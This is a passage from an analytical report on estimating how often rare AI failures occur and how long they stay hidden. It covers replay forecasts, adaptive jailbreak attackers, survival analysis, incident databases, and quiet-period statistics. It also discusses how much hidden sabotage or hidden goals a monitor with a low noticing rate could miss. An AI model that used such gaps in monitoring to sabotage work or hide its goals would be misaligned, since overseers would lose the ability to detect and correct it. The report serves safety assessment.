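| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 12,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 250 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.5 |

OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million replays would contain about five examples on average. OpenAI assumes that its audit catches a new behavior once there are ten examples, and the chance of a million replays containing at least ten is only 3%.

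A developer can measure rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. Suppose 1% of conversations account for 90% of the failures, and the developer can identify them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations overall would occur about once in 111,000 within that 1%, so a million replays from it would contain about nine examples. This works only if the developer has some idea which conversations are risky, which it may not have for an unfamiliar failure.

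Extrapolation can estimate rates below the floor because the behavior doesn't have to occur during testing, as long as some prompts come measurably close to producing it. It could therefore complement a replay for a catastrophic behavior that the developer can describe, such as helping with a biological weapon.

### Attackers who adapt and new uses

Both methods assume that future users will write the kinds of things the developer tested, but attackers adapt their prompts.

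Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Their forecast for 100,000 prompts assumes that the prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries will instead start changing that prompt. For the xenophobia question, 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the chance of success from one in a million to 19%. The forecast therefore gives a reasonable idea of how long a crowd with ready-made prompts would need to succeed, but it may greatly overestimate how long a skilled attacker would need.

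Replayed conversations include past attacks, but people developed those attacks against the old model. The new model may resist all of them and still fail against a method that someone invents soon after its release. The forecast for GPT‑5.4 was too low in six of the nine categories of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, and too high in only two. Users who adapted to the new model could have caused the low forecasts, but so could the faults in the simulated environment.

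New uses cause a similar problem even when no one means harm. Old conversations don't show how people use a feature that the developer adds on the day of release, such as the calendar connection in the earlier example. People also give a more capable model harder tasks, and they may trust it with decisions they would not have left to its predecessor.

The way people use a model also changes after its release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. They had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

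A developer can keep forecasting after release, when it no longer has to guess what people will ask. Jones and colleagues propose measuring the elicitation probabilities of real queries as they arrive and extrapolating from them. If the highest values began to climb, the developer would be warned before the first failure and could estimate how much longer it could run the model at low risk. The researchers have not tested this method on a live service.

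## What dated cases and quiet periods can show

Once a model is in use, people can learn from the dates when problems were found and from quiet periods, when nobody reported any, but both are easy to misread. Dates exist only for problems that someone has found, and a quiet period can mean either that no problem occurred or that nobody noticed one.

### Why a list of known cases understates the wait

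Suppose a model ships with ten hidden behaviors, and people discover them after 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560 days. Someone who compiles a list on the model's first anniversary finds seven of them, with a median wait of 40 days and a mean of 91. For all ten, the median is 120 days and the mean is 512. Every date on the list is correct, but its averages are too low because the three slowest cases have not yet been discovered.

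This gap can also create a false trend. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports a median of 8 years between a drug's launch and the first report of an adverse reaction, but only 4 years for drugs launched after 1960. Monitoring may well have improved, but newer drugs would show shorter delays even if it hadn't, because a drug launched ten years before such a list is compiled can appear on it only if its problem was found within those ten years. Likewise, every known problem in a language model released three months ago was found within three months.

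Start dates are often uncertain too, as they are for three of the five slow discoveries described earlier. A timeline should then give a range. Testing old versions can narrow the range, but outsiders usually can't test a closed model once the company has retired it.

People remember unusually fast and unusually slow discoveries. The average discovery time in a list that includes both depends mostly on how many of each the compiler chose.

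### Counting problems that are still waiting

*Survival analysis* is a branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, including cases where the event hasn't happened yet. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose a developer knows of five harmless faults in its assistant, leaves them in place, and records when users first report each one. Users report one after 30 days and another after 100. They have not yet reported the other three. One of these shipped later, so the developer has watched it for only 60 days, and it has watched the other two for 200. For the two reported faults, the average wait was 65 days.

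The *Kaplan–Meier method* uses all five faults. On day 30, users find one of the five, so 4/5 remain. The fault that shipped late was observed only until day 60, so it is not counted on day 100. Users find one of the other three that day, so an estimated 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, of such faults would last longer than 100 days.

If the chance of discovery is the same every day, the mean wait is roughly the total time watched divided by the number of discoveries:

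(30 + 100 + 60 + 200 + 200) / 2 = 295 days

That is more than four times the average of the completed waits.

The calculation works because the developer knew about the three faults that users had not reported. A behavior that nobody knows about can't be entered as "still waiting". Statisticians call an unfinished wait *censored*, and call data *truncated* when such cases are missing altogether. No formula can correct for the missing cases without an assumption about how many there are.

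### How long software flaws stay hidden

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the kind of private list that survival analysis needs. Their employer, the research organization RAND, had access to records of more than 200 *exploits*, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. A private group had collected them between 2002 and 2016. By the time of the study, 83 of the underlying flaws had become public and 79 had not, so a list of public cases would have missed nearly half of them.

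The flaws stayed hidden from the public for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter stayed hidden for no more than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. These times start when the private group found the flaw, so the full delay after the software's release was even longer.

Ablon and Bogart also estimate that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. That is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the flaws becoming public within 18 months. If the rate of loss were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% of the flaws in the first year. They used different methods for the two estimates, and the gap between them suggests that either could be off by a factor of two.

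Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual. It also notes that the study counts only public disclosures, so it can miss people who found the same flaw and kept quiet. This is a serious limitation for estimating the risk of attack, but not for estimating how long a flaw takes to become public.

According to The Intercept (2017), the researchers found that flaws in more widely available programs did not have shorter lives, and neither did severe flaws. Similarly, heavy use alone rarely revealed the language model problems that were slow to be discovered. But the survival estimates cover only 127 exploits, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of popularity.

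For 21 of the flaws, programmers removed the faulty code during a revision before anyone outside had discovered it was a security problem. Many language model faults probably disappear this way. GPT‑4o's scheduled retirement came only 21 months after its launch, and any behavior unique to it and still unknown then may never be recorded.

### The quiet period after a software release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured the time from release instead. They collected 700 versions of 38 popular programs and recorded when the first exploitable flaw in each became public. The median wait was 110 days, and waits ranged from one day to over three years.

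Clark and colleagues found that in 62% of the releases, the wait for the first flaw to be discovered was longer than the wait between the first and the second. At the median, it was 1.54 times as long. If people simply found the easiest flaws first, the first discovery should come quickly and later ones more slowly. Clark and colleagues call the initial quiet period the *honeymoon* and attribute it mainly to attackers needing time to become familiar with the software. After the first discovery, the same tools may also help find the next flaw, or the news may attract other attackers.

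The formulas for accidental discovery assume constant attention, but this study shows that deliberate search can depart far from that assumption. A quiet first month may mean that attackers are still learning how a product works. This learning seems to take less time with language models, since anyone can type a prompt and old jailbreaks often still work.

Like those old jailbreaks, some software flaws were already public when a new version shipped. When Clark and colleagues counted these flaws, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days, and the wait for the first flaw was no longer than the wait from the first to the second. Even so, half the releases went nearly three months without a reported flaw. All the releases in the sample had an exploitable flaw, so three quiet months were poor evidence that a program had none. The true waits may be longer, because the sample seems to leave out releases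 with no reported flaw.

### Safety problems in approved drugs

Regulators approve each drug on a known date, require testing beforehand, and monitor it afterward, but problems still take years to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research showing that about a third of new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* gives four years as the median time to a regulatory action.

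A study of cancer drugs shows how much the undiscovered cases matter. *Accelerated approval* lets a drug reach patients before its makers have finished gathering the usual evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such drugs later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That median apparently covers only the 36. For a quarter of those, the action took longer than 3.8 years, so about 27 of the 52 drugs, just over half, had one by then. The median wait for all 52 is therefore closer to 3.8 years than to 2.2, assuming the other 16 had been on the market at least that long.

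These waits don't apply directly to language models. ChatGPT can have more exposures in a day than a cancer drug has in decades, and a harmful reply comes without the long delay between taking a drug and developing a tumor. But researchers can still count cases the way these studies do, as long as someone records the right dates.

### Which dates AI incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm or near harm involving AI. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to date an incident by the harmful event or, in an ongoing episode, by the first known harm. Each attached news report or document has its own publication date. The forms described in the guide have no field for the AI system's release date.

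Subtracting the incident date from the date of the first report gives the time from the first known harm to publicity (T₄ − T₁), but leaves out the wait before the first occurrence. When editors can't establish when something happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit or complaint or, failing that, the date of the first public report. This shortens the calculated gap, possibly to zero, so the cases with the least certain start dates can look like the fastest discoveries.

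The guide also tells editors to leave out most test failures, degraded performance without serious consequences, and demonstrations of security weaknesses that nobody has exploited. That would exclude most launch-day jailbreaks and probably ChatGPT's goblins. Editors can record some of these as "issues", meaning alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

The database's contents also depend on what the public and experts submit, according to MIT, which publishes a timeline based on the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that such records unavoidably contain some uncertainty, for example about the cause and extent of the harm.

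The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of articles about events from the previous one to four days. Articles that appear later are likely to end up as a separate event. Coverage of OpenAI's August 26 report on the July attack against Hugging Face could therefore be recorded as a new incident. The published method mentions neither a model's release date nor the date someone discovered its fault.

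Both sources could still be a starting point. The AI Incident Database names the product or model when it is known, so a researcher could look up the release date. This would show how long known faults took to be discovered after release, but leave out faults that nobody has found. The two studies of production agent systems described earlier have the same limitation, since they timed only failures that somebody eventually detected.

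A better study could start with a developer's private log of unfixed, harmless faults and record when outsiders report each one. Faults that the developer can find may also be easier for outsiders to find, so the study would probably underestimate how long other faults take to be discovered. But it would include faults that nobody outside had reported.

### What a period without reports rules out

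A quiet period has no discoveries to date, but it still limits how common a problem can be. By the rule of three, if nobody reports a behavior in N exposures, the chance per exposure that it occurs *and* someone reports it is probably below 3/N:

pq < 3/N, so p < 3/(Nq)

Suppose a service has handled 10 billion messages without a report of a particular behavior, and each occurrence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported. Then the chance that a message leads to a report is below 3 in 10 billion, but the chance that it triggers the behavior can be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, the behavior would have occurred 30,000 times without anyone reporting it.

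The largest number of occurrences compatible with silence is N × 3/(Nq), or 3/q. N cancels out, so only better noticing lowers that number:

| Noticing probability *q* | Highest rate after 10 billion quiet messages | Possible unreported occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 in 1 billion | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 million | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 in 10,000 | 3 million |

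Without some estimate of *q*, a lack of reports puts no useful limit on *p*. After finding a fault, a developer can estimate *q* by searching saved conversations for earlier occurrences and counting how many led to a report. As a rough example, Anthropic's retrospective review found 141,006 cases of unintended internet access that the company had missed. If each case was a separate chance to notice the problem, *q* was probably below 1 in 47,000. But a few misconfigured tests may have produced most of the cases, so there may have been far fewer separate chances.

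An estimate of *q* from one fault may not apply to another, so a developer should use one from a similar problem, or a range if there isn't one. The developer should also leave out the most recent exposures. If reports typically take two weeks to reach an engineer, the developer can learn little from a lack of reports in the last two weeks.

### How far a quiet record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect operation implies about the future. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that the observer starts with no opinion about λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

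R = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The formula comes from weighting each possible rate by how well it explains the record. A rate λ produces t₀ quiet hours with probability e^(−λt₀), and *t* more with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all rates gives

R = ∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = [1/(t₀ + t)] / [1/t₀] = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 90 days without a report, the chance of another 90 days without one is 50%, and the chance of another year without one is 20%. The chance of a first report within the next 30 days is 25%. These figures assume steady traffic. If traffic doubles, the next 90 days will contain as many exposures as 180 days at the earlier rate, and the chance of no report in that time falls to one in three.

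This result means that a very low failure rate is hard to establish from a quiet period alone. The aircraft standard is one failure in a billion hours, and an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to another billion without one.

In a simple version of the model, prior knowledge counts as *b* quiet hours added to the t₀ observed, so the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. If the target median is a million hours and engineers can test for only a thousand, prior knowledge has to supply the other 999,000.

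Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that they had never set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per use, although others had cited them as doing so. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Computers had also become fast enough to run much longer tests, so the weak point was often the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result is correct.

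A popular chatbot is an extreme case of this. It can accumulate a billion exposures in a day, but it relies mostly on users to detect errors, and they may not know the right answer or bother to report a wrong one. A developer who wants to draw a stronger conclusion from the same record should usually pay to have more replies checked rather than wait for more traffic.

### Starting from a partial belief

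In practice, nobody assesses a new system in complete ignorance. But a standard Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts could defend such precise beliefs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes an alternative for self-driving cars called *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor only has to state how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. The calculation then uses the probabilities that fit this statement and give the most pessimistic result.

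Suppose the claim is that a behavior occurs in at most 1 in 10 million exposures. Before seeing the record, the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is even lower, at most 1 in 100 million. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 100 million if the assessor is right, and just above 1 in 10 million if not. After *n* exposures without an occurrence, confidence in the claim is at least

C = θe^(−n/100,000,000) / [θe^(−n/100,000,000) + (1 − θ)e^(−n/10,000,000)]

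To reach 95% confidence, an assessor who starts at 90% needs about 8 million exposures, one who starts at 50% needs 33 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 57 million. The rule of three requires 30 million, so a strong prior belief greatly reduces the testing needed, but starting at 50% doesn't reduce it.

These numbers hold only if someone notices every occurrence. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the number of exposures needed rises from 8 million to about 83 billion, or 33 days of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. That is feasible for OpenAI, but not for a service with 100,000 messages a day, which would need more than 2,000 years.

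Some versions of the method start from an assessor's confidence that the software has no fault of the relevant kind. If the assessor is 50% sure of that, the chance that any quiet period will be followed by another with as many exposures is at least 83%, compared with Littlewood and Strigini's 50%. Such confidence is rarely justified for a language model, because a model that has refused so far may still have a small chance of complying, as the repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues showed. It is easier to justify for ordinary software around the model, such as a rule that blocks network access.

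Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, adapt the method by dropping the assumption that each use is independent of the last and including the assessor's confidence that failures come in clusters. This matters for chatbots because the same user may keep running into the same fault.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at one stage of a deployment supports a safety claim about a limited period afterward. A chatbot developer could expand a staged rollout in the same way. A week with no problems found at 1% of traffic may justify a week at 2%, but it only weakly supports running at full scale for a year.

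These methods show how much of a conclusion comes from the record and how much from what the assessor already believed. The assessor still needs a good reason for that belief, and the difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini described remains.

### Citing an earlier model's record in a safety case

An earlier model's record can be such a reason, as in Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have hidden goals.

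Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If all *n* products of a method have succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If six earlier models had no hidden goals, the chance that the seventh has none is 7/8. The remaining one in eight chance of failure is far too high if the failure could be catastrophic. A developer with other evidence can justify a lower chance of failure, but then the six models contribute less to the conclusion.

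Even 7/8 may be too favorable, since calculating it requires assuming that the six models really had no hidden goals and that the seventh resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Anthropic recognized this problem when it gave the track record less weight for Claude Mythos Preview.

A model with no reported problems can also have undiscovered faults that its successor inherits. In the study by Clark and colleagues, 77% of the first flaws found in a new software version were already in an earlier one. Language models don't reuse code in the same way, but related models can share faults, as GPT‑2 and GPT‑3 did with glitch tokens.

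An outsider can't do much with a statement like "millions of people used the previous model without reporting sabotage". Suppose a developer wants to show that its new programming model won't deliberately insert security holes. A more useful account of the previous model might say:

- **Usage:** From March through August, the model handled 400 million coding sessions for 3 million people. In 10% of sessions, it had permission to change live systems.
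- **Monitoring:** An automated monitor read a random 5% of sessions. It caught 60% of the examples of sabotage that testers had planted. Employees reviewed every flag and found no real case.
- **Attack effort:** Experts spent 2,000 hours trying to make the model insert a security hole without the monitor catching it, and did not succeed.

With these figures, *q* is 5% × 60%, or 3%. The rate of sabotage was therefore probably below 1 in 4 million sessions, and up to 100 cases could have gone unseen. If the model would commit sabotage only when it had access to live systems, only 40 million sessions count, and the limit is 1 in 400,000. Real sabotage may also be subtler than the planted examples, in which case *q* is below 3% and both limits should be higher.

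The 2,000 hours give a similar limit. If success were equally likely in every hour, a successful attack would probably take at least 670 hours on average. But many people might try, and together they could reach that total quickly. The public spent more than 500 hours a day on Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, and at that rate 670 hours would take less than a day and a half. The safety case should therefore include an estimate of attackers' effort after release, as well as the amount of effort the testers put in.

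### What a new version invalidates

A record applies to the system that produced it. When the developer changes something, part of the record may still be useful:

| Change | What the old record still supports | What the developer has to establish again |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | A starting belief, if the old and new models behave alike | The rate of the behavior and resistance to attack |
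| New system prompt or product setting | Behavior that tests show to be unaffected | Anything the new instructions or setting might influence |
| New tool or feature | Use without it | Use with it |
| New monitor | Conclusions from before the change, with the old *q* | The new *q* |
| New group of users | Use by existing groups | Use by the new group |
| No change to the system, but a new attack method becomes public | Ordinary use | Resistance to attack |

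When developers fix a fault, the system's old record doesn't show that the new version is at least as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse this can make the system. People can gain confidence in the fix only by using the new version for a long time.

Conservative Bayesian methods can transfer some evidence from one version to the next, but they need an assumption about how likely it is that the change was an improvement. Suppose the old record gives 95% confidence that a behavior is rare enough, and engineers are 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Confidence in the new version could then be as low as 85%, because the 5% and 10% doubts can add up. Even if more use of the old version removed all doubt about it, the guaranteed confidence in the new version would not exceed 90%.

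The engineers can raise that figure only by learning more about the change. They can give both versions the same conversations, test any new features separately, and repeat the earlier attacks. These tests can reveal changes in common behaviors within days. For behaviors too rare to appear in them, the engineers have to wait for the new version to build up its own record.
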